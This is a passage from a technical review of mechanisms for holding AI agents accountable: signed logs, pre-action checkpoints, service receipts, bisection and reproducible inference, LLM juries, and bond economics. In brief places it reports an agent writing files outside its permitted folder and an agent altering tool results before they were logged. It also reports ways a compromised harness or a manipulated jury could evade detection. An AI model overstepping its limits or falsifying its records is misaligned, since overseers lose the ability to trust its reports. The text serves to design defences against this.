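If the provider later changes the quote in record 2, h₂ changes and so does h₃. The provider can recompute both, but it can't change the h₃ that the user already holds.

The hash p₃ addresses a gap in an ordinary chain. The software writes the record of a call only after the call returns, so a provider could make the payment and then never sign the record. The user would hold h₂, which would match a two-record session. To prevent this, the software signs a pre-action checkpoint that fixes the tool, the arguments and the call's identifier. It makes the payment only after the user's software has checked and stored that checkpoint. If another record, such as an approval, arrives in the meantime, the software signs the checkpoint again to follow that record, so the announced call is always the next record.

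A user who files a challenge with p₃ holds a signed statement that record 3 should be an $800 payment to a particular merchant. The adjudicator looks for that call in the provider's record. If the provider submits only the first two records, or replaces the payment with another search, the record doesn't match the checkpoint and the user wins.

Hua and colleagues tried two such deletions on a live ledger. In both cases the agent wrote a file outside its permitted folder, and the provider deleted the entry before publishing any hash that covered it. The challenge with a signed checkpoint succeeded, but the one without failed because the remaining record looked clean. Users who don't keep checkpoints have to rely on the ones the software publishes on the ledger. By default, it publishes one after ten new records or thirty seconds, and until then the provider can alter a record unnoticed.

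The published procedure may let dishonest users win challenges over payments that never happened. If the user's software doesn't confirm that it has stored a pre-action checkpoint, the recording software cancels the call and logs that it did not run. But the adjudicator accepts a record against a pre-action checkpoint only if the record contains the announced call and shows that it ran. Read literally, this lets a user keep the checkpoint, withhold the confirmation and win the challenge because the adjudicator rejects the record of the cancelled call. If the adjudicator accepted every "did not run" entry, a provider could relabel a real payment, so the adjudicator would also need the recording software's signature on the entry.

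### Why missing records count against the provider

Hua and colleagues let the user win when the record is missing or doesn't match its hashes, because otherwise the provider's best defence would be to delete the record. The user also wins if the rule's program is missing or fails to run.

An honest provider can lose this way too. A crash can erase records that are still in memory and haven't been stored. If the user already holds a checkpoint covering a lost record, the provider can no longer match it and has to pay. Hua and colleagues point out that a payout therefore doesn't prove that the agent broke a rule. Anyone who judges an agent by its number of payouts will mistake some crashes for misconduct.

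Recourse sends covered claims with missing evidence to arbitration. This gives an honest provider a chance to explain why the evidence is missing, but someone then has to judge the explanation.

### Four levels of evidence

How far a receipt can be trusted depends on who signed it and who else can check it. In Recourse, a receipt for an action identifies the contract, the job and the affected resource. It also contains a timestamp, one or more signatures, and hashes of the request and of the data before and after the action. Bindschaedler and colleagues sort receipts into four levels, and each contract states in advance which level it requires.

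| Level | Source of the evidence | Who can check it | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Public data that lets anyone replay the action | Anyone | Succeeds unless someone disputes it in time |
| L1 | A receipt signed by the service that carried out the action | Anyone with that service's verification key | Succeeds unless someone disputes it in time |
| L2 | A receipt signed by software on the agent provider's side | Someone who relies on a key known to the agent provider | Goes to arbitration |
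| L3 | The claimant's own account | Whoever reviews the dispute | Follows the contract's default |

(Bindschaedler and colleagues use "provider" for the company behind the tool, such as a database host, and "operator" for the party that runs the agent.)

Evidence for the $800 payment could fall at any of these levels. A cryptocurrency transfer would be L0 because it is visible on a public ledger. A receipt signed by the card processor would be L1, a record signed by software running alongside the agent would be L2, and a buyer's unsupported report that money is missing would be L3.

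On this scale, the session records in Hua and colleagues' system are L2 evidence, because the agent provider installs and runs the software that produces and signs them. Recourse would not pay automatically on such evidence. Hua and colleagues' adjudicator treats it as decisive once the hashes match, because they assume that the recording software is honest. This assumption lets the system cover any tool used through the recording software, even if the company behind the tool does not cooperate.

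### Receipts from the receiving service

L1 evidence requires the other side of the transaction to sign. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol for this called Sello. When an agent calls a service, it presents an authorization token that contains its owner's public encryption key. The service carries out or refuses the request and writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it, and publishes it in a transparency log, a public list that nobody can alter without detection. The owner later searches the log for receipts linked to the token, checks their signatures, and decrypts their contents.

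The agent provider never holds the service's signing key, so it can't forge or edit these receipts even if it controls everything the agent runs on. Figuera compares Sello with seven other receipt systems and finds that the receiving service doesn't sign receipts in any of them. This finding seems a little too strict, because he describes one of them, Signet, as a system where the server an agent calls signs receipts for its responses with its own key.

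Receipts from services have gaps of their own:

- An agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts, and the owner can't tell this apart from an agent that did nothing.
- A service can work with the agent provider and sign a false receipt. If the real action would have involved several services, the absence of receipts from the others is a warning sign, but it isn't proof.
- A service can sign an old event again as if it were new. Figuera has owners treat receipts with the same details and the same second as one event, which wouldn't catch a service that also writes in a new time.
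- A log can return ten matching receipts when it holds twenty, and all ten will pass every check. An owner who needs the full set has to search several independent logs, download the whole log or use one that can prove its answers are complete.

The largest obstacle is that services gain little by taking part, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. This may be hard to change. In the purchasing case, an unlisted merchant that has just received $800 has no obvious reason to help the buyer prove the payment. A card processor is a more promising witness because it handles payments to all merchants and doesn't depend on any one of them.

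A receipt from the merchant or processor also can't show whether the buyer allowed the payment, because neither knows what is on the buyer's list. To prove a violation, the buyer would still need the registered rule and any approvals. The buyer may also need another source to establish the amount, since the standard fields of a Sello receipt record the request only as a hash.

### False records from a compromised harness

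Hua and colleagues' recording software runs inside the harness, the software that passes the agent's requests to its tools and returns the results. They assume its records are true, so they exclude both attacks that change the harness and work that the agent hands to another agent that has no recording software.

This exclusion matters because the recording software creates the session's private key and signs with it. If an attacker takes over the harness, or the provider modifies it, the harness can pay $800 to the unlisted merchant while recording an $800 payment to an approved one. The provider registered the key on time, the signature is valid, and the session and sequence number are correct. The pre-action checkpoint contains the same false payment as the later record, so the chain matches too, and the adjudicator gets "satisfied" when it runs the rule.

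If an agent changes a tool result before the recording software receives it, the software will sign the altered version. The altered tool results that METR found in the Hugging Face incident are a similar case.

Moving the key to an independent signer helps only if the signer also gets its information independently. Keita and Homan point out that a compromised operating system can feed false readings to a program that observes a computation. The signer would then put a valid signature on false data.

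The buyer's best chance is evidence from outside the harness, such as a card statement or a processor's signed receipt naming the real merchant. Recourse could use the receipt as L1 evidence for a loss that its contract covers. Neither document would change the verdict in Hua and colleagues' system, because the adjudicator applies the rule only to the session record.

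## Deciding a dispute

Even when the evidence is sound, an adjudicator must compare it with the claim and decide who wins. To decide whether an agent used the wrong model, the adjudicator checks a computation. To decide whether it broke a rule, the adjudicator checks a record against the rule. To decide whether it did poor work, the adjudicator has to form an opinion.

### Halving the disagreement

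A smart contract can't easily check a language model's computation by repeating it, because the computation is too large. According to *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024), multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 grids of whole numbers on Ethereum would take over 3 billion gas, the unit that measures computing work there. That is far above the limit for one batch of transactions. A language model with seven billion parameters does several times that much arithmetic for every token (a word or part of a word) it produces.

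Bisection gets around this limit by narrowing the dispute to a single step, which the contract can afford to run. Both parties describe the computation as a sequence of states S₀, S₁, …, Sₙ, where a state is everything in the machine's memory after a given step. They agree on S₀, which contains the model and the input, and disagree on Sₙ, which contains the answer. Each round then goes like this:

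1. The challenger declares the state at the midpoint of the disputed stretch.
2. The provider agrees or disagrees with it.
3. If the provider agrees, the dispute moves to the second half of the stretch. If the provider disagrees, it moves to the first half.

After every round, the parties still agree on the state at the start of the remaining stretch and disagree on the state at its end. When only one step remains, the contract runs it from the agreed state and compares the result with what the parties declared.

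Suppose the computation has eight steps and the parties' results first differ at step 6.

| Round | Disputed stretch | Midpoint | Do they agree on it? | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | State 0 to state 8 | State 4 | Yes | State 4 to state 8 |
| 2 | State 4 to state 8 | State 6 | No | State 4 to state 6 |
| 3 | State 4 to state 6 | State 5 | Yes | State 5 to state 6 |

The contract then runs step 6 from state 5.

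A dispute over n steps takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up. With 1,048,576 steps, one round leaves 524,288 steps in dispute, ten rounds leave 1,024 and twenty rounds leave one. Doubling the length of the computation adds only one round.

The states themselves are far too large to put on a ledger, so the parties post hashes of them. Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2026), in *Game of Coding*, give an example with four steps, whose results are z₁ to z₄. The provider combines the hashes in pairs:

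a = h(h(z₁), h(z₂))

b = h(h(z₃), h(z₄))

r = h(a, b)

This structure is a Merkle tree, and its root r commits the provider to all four results. A challenger who gets different results computes a different root. Both sides then reveal the two values beneath their roots. If they agree on a and differ on b, the first disagreement must be in z₃ or z₄, so they reveal the values beneath b. If z₃ differs, the contract runs the third step on z₂, which both sides accept.

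The same structure lets a party show the contract a small part of a large memory. In opML, the tree covers the memory in 32-byte pieces. The parties supply only the pieces that the disputed step uses and the hashes that connect them to the agreed root.

Bisection needs at least one honest party to reach the right answer. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) points out that if every party has computed dishonestly, the procedure still eliminates all but one and accepts the survivor's wrong result.

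### Bisection for machine learning

opML was an early attempt to apply this method to machine learning. Conway and colleagues report that it could run a version of the LLaMA language model with seven billion parameters on an ordinary PC without a graphics chip (GPU).

opML translates the computation into instructions for a simple simulated machine so that a contract can run any single step. That machine can address at most 4 GB of memory, too little for the model, which takes up about 26 GB. It also can't use a GPU, so running the whole model on it would be extremely slow.

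Conway and colleagues split the dispute into two phases. The parties first bisect the model's operations, such as matrix multiplications, which they can run at full speed on their own hardware. After they find the disputed operation, they translate only that one into simple instructions for a simulated machine and bisect those instructions. The machine loads data only when it needs it, so the whole model never has to fit in memory.

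For example, a model might have 1,024 operations that each take 1,024 instructions. The total is again 1,048,576 instructions, and the dispute again takes 20 rounds, ten to find the operation and ten to find the instruction. Splitting the dispute saves no rounds, but each party has to commit to only about 2,048 states instead of more than a million.

### Why honest machines disagree

Bisection depends on two honest parties getting identical states when they run the same computation, but on modern hardware they often get different ones. Computers store most numbers in a model with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of the operations can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

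A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different GPUs split them differently. Even a single machine can change the order between runs, for example when it processes a request alongside a different number of other users' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) notes that the same model can therefore give different outputs to the same prompt under identical settings. The differences start out tiny, but they can change which word the model picks when two candidates are almost equally likely, and the rest of the output may then change too.

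Deliberate randomness is easier to deal with. Models often pick words partly at random, but the software derives its random numbers from a starting value called a seed, which a provider can commit to in advance. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes the arithmetic as the harder problem.

An honest provider can therefore lose its stake over a rounding difference. A hash doesn't show how far apart two results are, so a discrepancy in the eighth decimal place looks the same as one caused by a swapped model. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues conclude that optimistic verification doesn't work for approximate computing. Their conclusion holds for systems that compare hashes of ordinary GPU results, but other designs make the results identical or tolerate small differences. opML made them identical, with a small loss of accuracy, by using whole-number arithmetic and software that rounds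 the same way on every machine.

### Identical results or tolerated differences

Verde includes a library called RepOps ("reproducible operators") that performs floating-point operations in the same order on every GPU it supports, so honest providers with different hardware get bit-for-bit identical results. Arun and colleagues measured less than 30% overhead on large matrix multiplications and around 60% when running or training a Llama model with one billion parameters. Under their procedure, at least two providers also run the same job from the start, which at least doubles the computation. They estimate the total at less than ten times the original computation, compared with at least 10,000 times for a cryptographic proof.

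If the providers disagree, a referee finds the operation where their results first differ and runs only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed for the whole model. Verde also works for training. Hashing a model with eight billion parameters takes about 15 seconds, so hashing it after every training step would add a lot of time. Instead, the providers save a limited number of checkpoints and, in a dispute, repeat only the training between two of them. With 20 checkpoints at each level of detail, they repeat less than 6% of the training.

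EigenAI gets identical results by fixing the GPU model, driver version, software and random seed in the user's request, and by using custom code that keeps additions in a set order. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, ran prompts on two machines with Nvidia H100 chips, and the hashes matched in all 10,000 runs. Fixing the order added about 1.8% to the model's response time. None of the results matched between an H100 and an older A100, although the raw scores differed by only about one part in ten million. Anyone checking a result therefore needs the same GPU model.

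Ten thousand matches are good evidence, but if the runs were independent, the true mismatch rate could still be as high as about 0.03%. The team also found that faulty memory had caused mismatches during testing, and now requires error-correcting memory. An outside observer can't distinguish an honest provider with faulty memory from one that is cheating.

Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, accept results that differ slightly. They use two limits for each operation in the model:

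- The theoretical limit is the largest rounding error that the rules of floating-point arithmetic allow. An honest result can never exceed it, but it is loose enough to leave room for tampering.
- The empirical limit comes from running the model on several kinds of GPU beforehand and recording how much honest results differ. For language models, it is 100 to 1,000 times tighter.

A challenger reruns the model and opens a dispute if the answer differs from the provider's by more than the empirical limit. The provider divides the model into parts, the challenger picks the first part whose output is too far off, and they repeat this on that part until one operation remains. The dispute is then decided using the theoretical limit, if possible. Otherwise, a small committee reruns the operation and votes on whether the provider's result is within the empirical limit.

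Yao and colleagues tested four models on four kinds of GPU and tried to tamper with the results without exceeding the limits. With the empirical limits, no attack succeeded and no honest result failed, even when they made the limits three times looser. With only the theoretical limits, up to 2.4% of attacks on an eight-billion-parameter model succeeded. They designed the system for models with public weights, but say that a provider with a secret model could also benefit if it shared the necessary commitments with approved parties.

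| | RepOps (Arun and colleagues) | EigenAI (Alves and colleagues) | TAO (Yao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results match if | All bits are the same | All bits are the same | The difference is within the limit |
| Hardware | Different GPUs | One GPU model | Different GPUs |
| Measured cost | Under 30% on large matrix multiplications, about 60% on a whole model | 1.8% more time | 0.3% more time |
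| Measured errors | None expected, because the order is fixed | No mismatches in 10,000 runs on one GPU model, no matches between two | No false alarms, and 0% to 2.4% of attacks succeeded |
| Who decides | A referee that runs one operation | A committee that reruns the whole request | A limit check or a committee, for one operation |

The overheads were measured on different models and hardware, so they allow only a rough comparison of the designs. Much of the gap between RepOps and EigenAI is probably because RepOps has the harder task of producing identical results on different GPUs. A provider whose machines are all the same has little reason to accept the extra overhead.

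Tolerances are harder to set for training, where small differences build up. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures how much model updates vary between honest runs and rejects training that differs by more. No attack succeeded in its tests, but its checks rejected honest work in up to 0.5% of cases, or 1.1% when a limit was reused in a new setting. A provider gets paid only if every training interval checked in a random audit passes. If each interval had a separate 0.5% chance of being wrongly rejected, an audit of ten would reject an honest provider almost 5% of the time.

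### How EigenAI decides a challenge

EigenAI encrypts each request and response and publishes them with a signed receipt. Anyone can then dispute the result during the challenge window by filing what Alves and colleagues call a full challenge:

1. The system selects a committee from the verifiers who have locked up money, with a greater chance for those who have locked up more.
2. Each member starts an isolated hardware environment that can prove which software it is running. The servers that hold parts of the decryption key release them only to such an environment.
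3. The environment decrypts the request, runs the model again and compares its output with the provider's, byte by byte.
4. Each member votes "match" or "no match".
5. If at least two thirds vote "match", the result stands. Otherwise, the provider loses its stake and the output that most members obtained replaces the disputed one.

Under the last rule, the system can slash a provider even when most of the committee agrees with its output. If five of nine members vote "match", the provider has a majority but not two thirds, so the system slashes it and then replaces its output with the majority's, which is the same output. A better rule would slash the provider only if two thirds agreed that the output was wrong, and call a new committee when neither side reached that threshold.

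As written, the rule lets dishonest members have an honest provider slashed with just over a third of the votes, though they need two thirds to approve a false result.

Alves and colleagues assume that at least two thirds of the locked money belongs to honest verifiers. This doesn't guarantee that every committee has enough honest members. Even if 80% of the money is in honest hands, a randomly selected committee of nine with equal votes would have fewer than six honest members about 9% of the time. For a committee of 99, the chance of falling short of two thirds is well under 1%. Alves and colleagues say in one place that the committee represents a large majority of the locked money and in another that a small committee is enough. They also announce measurements of what a full challenge costs but report none, so it's hard to tell how large a committee would be practical.

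### What an honest majority adds

In opML and Verde, one honest party is enough to win a dispute, even if everyone else colludes, because a contract or referee runs the last step itself. *EigenAI* makes a similar claim in its abstract, that one honest machine is enough to detect fraud. But a single honest watcher can detect a wrong output, file a challenge and still lose the dispute if most of the committee is dishonest.

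Requiring only one honest validator, rather than an honest majority, can make a large difference. Conway and colleagues consider ten validators, each with a 50% chance of being dishonest. The chance that at least one is honest is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9%, while the chance that more than half are honest is only about 38%. These figures assume that the validators' honesty is independent, which is doubtful if one company can run several of them. They also assume that an honest validator checks.

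A system that relies on one honest challenger still needs an honest majority, because the contract that runs the last step lives on a ledger. Conway and colleagues themselves class Ethereum as a system that depends on most of its validators being honest. A committee adds a second, usually much smaller group whose majority has to be honest. EigenAI also relies on the isolated hardware working as promised. TAO needs an honest committee majority only when the theoretical limit can't settle the dispute.

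Rerunning the model, like a cryptographic proof, can show that the model produced the instruction to pay $800, but not that the buyer allowed the payment.

### Checking a rule

In Hua and colleagues' system, nobody reruns the model. Once the contract has accepted the buyer's claim, the adjudicator works through these steps:

1. It waits for the provider to send a signed copy of the session record and the rule's settings.
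2. It hashes the complete record and the settings and compares them with the ledger. It also recomputes every checkpoint that the software published during the session.
3. If the buyer attached a checkpoint, it checks that the record reproduces it.
4. It looks for the checking program with the registered hash.
5. It runs the program on the record.

If one of the first four steps fails, the buyer wins and the adjudicator never considers what the agent did. In the $800 case, the evidence matches and the program returns "violated". The adjudicator sends the verdict to the contract, which checks that it comes from the right adjudicator and that the claim is still open.

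The contract also requires the hash of the finished session to be on the ledger before it accepts a verdict of "satisfied". Otherwise, a provider could leave the session open and win with a record it had never fully committed to.

The adjudicator has no discretion, since anyone with the same inputs would reach the same verdict. Hua and colleagues found that checking a record with 10,000 entries took about 0.3 seconds. But the contract checks only who sent the verdict, so a bribed adjudicator could report "satisfied" without running the check. The design therefore relies on one party being honest rather than on an honest majority of a committee.

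Hua and colleagues suggest removing this dependence by having the provider produce a zero-knowledge proof, which would let the contract verify the outcome of the checks without revealing the record. Bisection would also work in principle, because the rule is a fixed program running on fixed data, but the challenger would need the full record to take part, and some of it may be private.

### Facts outside the record

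Suppose the agent pays an approved merchant and the paper never arrives. No program can find this in the session record, and rerunning the model wouldn't reveal it. *AGNT2* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), a design for a ledger on which agents buy services from each other, describes this kind of problem as normal. It says that disputes between people are typically about a wrong amount of money, while those between agents are typically about a poor result. Yet the design's fraud proofs cover only computation errors, and the paper leaves disputes about quality to future work.

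One way to settle facts is optimistic assertion with escalation, used by UMA, a system that supplies facts to smart contracts. Someone posts a statement, such as "the merchant had not delivered the paper by June 1", together with a bond. If nobody disputes it before a deadline, contracts treat it as true. If someone posts a matching bond and disputes it, holders of UMA's token vote on the question. Most statements never reach a vote, so the system takes little effort to run as long as the threat of a vote keeps people honest.

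Kleros, an online arbitration service, draws jurors at random from people who have locked up its token, and those who have locked up more are more likely to be chosen. Jurors who vote with the majority earn money, and those who vote against it lose some of their tokens. The losing side can appeal to a larger jury.

Paying jurors to agree with each other works well when the truth is the easiest answer to agree on. A juror who sees a delivery receipt will expect the others to see it too. But on a question like whether the paper was overpriced, a juror does best by giving the answer they expect most others to give, even after finding good evidence that the majority is wrong. Token votes have a similar weakness, since voters may gain or lose money depending on the answer.

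### Challenging the adjudicators

An adjudicator can also make mistakes. In *Operator*, Shi and Joo (2025) propose letting people challenge an adjudicator's rulings just as they can challenge the original work. An agent does a job and puts up a bond. If someone challenges the result, the system selects a verifier, who also has money at risk, to decide the dispute. Anyone can then challenge the ruling during its own challenge period, which brings in a new verifier. This continues until a result or ruling goes unchallenged for a full challenge period.

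Shi and Joo give a condition that each bond has to meet:

B > F / Pₑ

The bond B has to exceed F/Pₑ, where F is the cost of showing that there is an error and Pₑ is the estimated probability that there is one. Someone who checks a ruling then expects to gain at least as much as they spend. If it costs $50 to check a verifier's ruling and 10% of rulings are wrong, the bond has to exceed $500. If only 1% are wrong, it has to exceed $5,000.

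This condition doesn't support Shi and Joo's conclusion that honest behaviour is always the best strategy. It makes looking for errors worthwhile, but doesn't account for how much a verifier could gain from a false ruling. A verifier with a $600 bond can still profit from a $10,000 bribe, even if they are certain to be caught. Shi and Joo also use Pₑ for both the chance that a result is wrong and the chance that someone challenges a wrong result. These can be very different, since a common error may be hard to spot.

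Repeated challenges have a deeper problem in disputes about quality. Shi and Joo assume that somebody can demonstrate any error at a limited cost, and they tell designers to admit only tasks where this is practical. A missing delivery may meet this requirement, but an overpriced box of paper often won't, because two careful verifiers can reach opposite conclusions without either making a demonstrable error. The first verifier would then lose its bond for a reasonable opinion when the second ruled against it. Shi and Joo suggest publishing standards in advance, for example on whether the wording of a task or its purpose comes first. This would help, but as the standards become more precise, the dispute turns into one about a written rule, which a program can decide more cheaply.

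### AI juries

Human jurors take time and may cost more than the $800 in dispute, so some designers use language models instead. GenLayer is a blockchain for contracts that need judgement. Each of its validators, the machines that process transactions, has access to a language model. A contract can send them a question in ordinary language, such as whether an invoice was reasonable for the goods delivered. The jury starts with five validators. One proposes an answer, and the others vote on whether to accept it. A party that disagrees with the result can appeal, which brings in more validators.

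The argument for larger juries is Condorcet's jury theorem, from the 18th century. If n jurors each have a probability p of being right, n is odd, and their errors are independent, the probability of a correct majority is:

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k jurors from n. With five jurors who are right 80% of the time, three or more of them have to be right:

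| Correct jurors | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3 | 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² | 20.5% |
| Exactly 4 | 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 | 41.0% |
| All 5 | 0.8⁵ | 32.8% |
| A correct majority | | 94.2% |

With eleven jurors, the probability of a correct majority is about 99%. An appeal from five jurors to eleven would therefore cut the error rate from about 6% to about 1%.

The theorem also implies that larger juries do worse when each juror is wrong more often than right. On a kind of question where each juror is right 40% of the time, a jury of five reaches the right answer about 32% of the time and a jury of eleven about 25%. If models tend to misjudge a certain type of invoice, appealing to more of them makes a wrong verdict more likely.

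### When the jurors share their mistakes

The calculation assumes that jurors make mistakes independently, but language models learn from much of the same text and often fail on the same cases. The parties to a dispute also write some of the text that the jurors read. If a merchant finds a description that leads one model to accept an inflated price as normal, the same description may well work on the others.

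Even a small proportion of shared errors can limit a jury's accuracy. Suppose each juror is right 80% of the time overall, but in 10% of cases a misleading detail fools every juror at once. In the remaining cases, the jurors err independently. A jury of five then reaches the right verdict in about 89% of cases and a jury of eleven in about 90%, which is the limit for a jury of any size.

Measurements suggest that real models share far more than this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models that were each right about 68% of the time. Based on the jury theorem, the majority should have been correct in about 94% of cases, but it was correct in only 72%, barely better than a single model. Some questions are hard for every model, but this explained only 6.8% of the gap between the predicted and actual figures.

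Agreement among the judges was also weaker evidence than it appears. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. A system that treats unanimous verdicts as certain would be wrong in about one in eleven of them.

*SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for the effect of shared errors on a panel. If each of K judges has error rate ε and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the variance of the panel's error is:

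(1/K) × ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

If judges err independently, a panel makes steadily fewer errors as it grows. If their errors have an average correlation of ρ, K judges are worth only K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured an average correlation of 0.391, so its nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At the same correlation, a jury of five is worth about 1.95 independent judges and a jury of eleven about 2.24, so the appeal that seemed to remove most of the errors would add only about 0.3 of an independent vote. The correlation was measured on benchmark questions and may differ in disputes over invoices, but it would have to be much lower for the appeal to work as well as the theorem predicts.

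Letting the models choose the strongest panel or argue with each other doesn't solve the problem. In *SLMJury*'s tests, the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge. Debates made the results worse, and none did better than its strongest member alone.

AI juries still offer some protection. If separate parties run the models, bribing or hacking one of them won't decide the case, and a majority can outvote a model that fails at random. When the models share an error, an appeal would need jurors who make different errors, such as people who can ask the merchant's other customers what they paid. Choosing a varied panel of models is harder because, as *SLMJury* points out, a designer would need to know in advance which cases each model gets wrong.

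## Setting the stake and the challenger's bond

A correct verdict deters cheating only if losing a dispute costs the provider more than it gains by cheating. The challenger's bond must likewise make false claims unprofitable, but if the bond is too large, honest users stop making claims too.

### How much the provider must stand to lose

Suppose the provider secretly owns the unlisted merchant and so profits when the agent pays it $800. Call this gain G. The provider keeps G even if the buyer wins the dispute, because the contract takes the penalty from the stake and has no hold over the merchant. If q is the probability that someone catches and proves the violation, and S is the slash, the provider's average profit is:

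G − qS

Cheating therefore loses money on average only if:

S > G/q

For the $800 payment, the slash has to exceed $1,600 if q is 0.5 and $8,000 if q is 0.1.

S is the loss for one violation, which can be much smaller than the stake. If Hua and colleagues' fixed payout is set at $1,000, a $10,000 stake deters an $800 theft only if q is above 80%, and raising the stake to $100,000 doesn't change that. The provider may also know more about q than the designer does. If it can tell which buyers never read their statements, it can choose to cheat only those buyers, and a slash based on the average buyer's q will be too small to deter it.

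A smaller slash is enough if the system can hold back the gain. The provider then profits only when it isn't caught, and the condition becomes S > G(1 − q)/q, which gives $800 at q = 0.5 and $7,200 at q = 0.1. *PACT* (Sharma, 2026), an experimental proposal for contracts between agents, uses an escrow that pays the seller only after a verifier has passed the work. Each contract also declares a probability of detection, so the escrow service can check the size of the bond before it locks any funds. In Sharma's example contract, the declared probability is 1 and the seller posts only $18 on a $180 job. This is enough if the verifier never makes a mistake. If the verifier passes bad work and a challenge succeeds later, the seller already has the $180, and the bond covers only a tenth of it.

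None of this deters accidents, because nobody weighs a gain against the penalty beforehand. When an agent misreads a merchant's name, for example, the provider earns nothing. The stake may lead the provider to test its agent more carefully, but some accidents will still happen. The stake then serves to compensate the victim, so its size should depend on the victim's loss. A stake of $800 would compensate the buyer, but at q = 0.1, deterring a dishonest provider would take $8,000.

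### A bond that makes false claims unprofitable

In Hua and colleagues' system, a provider loses a dispute if it doesn't respond within three days. Someone could therefore file false claims against many providers and collect from the few that miss the deadline, for example during an outage.

Let f be the share of false claims that go unanswered, P the payout, B the bond and c the cost of filing. A false claim earns P with probability f and loses B otherwise, so the average profit is:

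fP − (1 − f)B − c

This is negative if:

B > (fP − c)/(1 − f)

With f = 5%, P = $800 and c = $2, the bond must exceed $40. At exactly $40, someone who files 100 false claims collects $4,000 from the five that succeed, loses $3,800 in bonds on the other 95, pays $200 in filing costs and breaks even.

The formula uses an average value of f, but an attacker can choose when to file. If a provider is visibly offline and f rises to 95% for a few days, the bond would have to exceed $15,160. No ordinary user could post that much, so the time allowed for an answer has to be longer than most outages. The bond also does little to deter a competitor who only wants to keep the provider busy and will pay $40 per claim. Giving lost bonds to the provider, as Hua and colleagues do, at least covers some of the cost of answering.

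### Small claims and large bonds

An honest user can lose a bond too, perhaps because of a mistake about what the rule covers. If the user expects to win with probability p, claiming makes sense only if:

pP > (1 − p)B + c

A user with a $20 claim who is 60% sure of winning is better off not filing a challenge if the bond is $40. On average, they would expect to gain $12, lose $16 from the bond and pay $2 to file.

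The bond wasn't necessary in this case, because a false claim for $20 would earn $1 on average at f = 5%, less than the $2 filing cost. A designer can avoid much of the problem by basing each bond on the claim's payout instead of charging everyone the same amount.

Users who are sure of winning a dispute still need the money for a bond. Cartesi's *Bonds*, which describes the disputes on its rollup, warns that high bonds limit who can afford to take part. It adds that abolishing bonds would be worse, because a wealthy attacker could post one false claim after another until the honest side had spent all its money on transaction fees.

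Cartesi refunds the cost of defending a correct result. The refund for each step is the lowest of three amounts: the contract's balance, a set fraction of the bond, and the transaction fee plus a small profit. The winner also receives any bonds that remain at the end. However, an honest participant may need three bonds in one dispute, one for each level of detail, and refunds don't reduce this deposit. When several honest participants submit the same step, only the first transaction succeeds, and the others pay fees that aren't refunded. Cartesi proposes sending these steps through a private relay to avoid this race.

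Recourse relies on a different kind of refund, in which the loser's deposit repays the winner's arbitration fee if a dispute goes to arbitration at Kleros. Bindschaedler and colleagues base this protection on Kleros's rules and did not test it.

Pooling a bond reduces each person's deposit. If the agent paid the same unlisted merchant $20 for each of 20 buyers, each buyer could contribute $2 to a single $40 bond. This works for faults that affect many users in the same way, if the adjudicator can decide all their claims together. A user with an unusual complaint has nobody to pool with. An investor could post the bond in return for part of the payout, but a $20 payout leaves little to share.

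### When a watcher challenges

In Recourse, the customer starts by claiming compensation and posting a bond. A watcher who thinks the claim is false or inflated can dispute it by posting another bond. Watchers therefore protect the provider's money from dishonest customers.

Let b be the customer's bond, g the ratio of the watcher's bond to b, and c the cost of inspecting the claim. If the watcher wins with probability p and the winner takes the loser's bond, the watcher's average profit is:

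pb − (1 − p)gb − c

Setting this to zero gives the threshold above which a dispute pays:

p* = (g + c/b)/(1 + g)

Suppose the customer's bond is $100 and inspection costs $2, so c/b is 0.02. If the watcher also has to post $100, g is 1 and the threshold is 0.51. If the watcher posts only $25, g is 0.25 and the threshold falls to about 0.22.

These figures change if the system keeps part of the losing bond. If the winner receives only half, the threshold becomes (g + c/b)/(½ + g).

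| Watcher's bond | Winner gets the whole losing bond | Winner gets half |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the customer's (g = 1) | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| A quarter of the customer's (g = 0.25) | 0.22 | 0.36 |

If the bonds are equal, a watcher who is 60% sure a claim is false would dispute it in the first case but not in the second.

Bindschaedler and colleagues treat g as something the provider can adjust, and recommend a lower threshold for actions that are valuable or that few people watch. A lower threshold also makes harassment cheaper, since a watcher who risks only $25 can force a valid claim into a dispute. In practice, the provider may not be able to adjust g, because Recourse sends these claims to UMA, where a disputer has to match the first bond, so g is 1. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't say how UMA divides a losing bond, and their formula assumes that the winner gets all of it. A provider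 should check the actual share before relying on 0.51.

The formula includes the cost of inspection in the decision to dispute, but a watcher has to inspect the claim before estimating p. By then the $2 has already been spent, so with equal bonds and full payment, disputing pays whenever p is above 0.50. Whether watchers inspect claims at all depends on how often they expect to find a false one.

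### Who receives a slashed stake

Hua and colleagues' design pays the victim. This compensates users and gives them a reason to check their own sessions, but it also makes fraud possible. A buyer who secretly owns the unlisted merchant could trick the agent into paying it $800 and then collect the $1,000 payout. Limiting the payout to the buyer's loss would only reduce the profit to $800, because the buyer still has the $800 paid to the merchant.

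Most rollups' stated rules give challengers nearly all of a confiscated deposit, according to *Hollow Victory* (Lee, 2025). Arbitrum guaranteed only 1%, though its governing body could award more. Paying challengers encourages checking, but the people harmed by the false result may get nothing.

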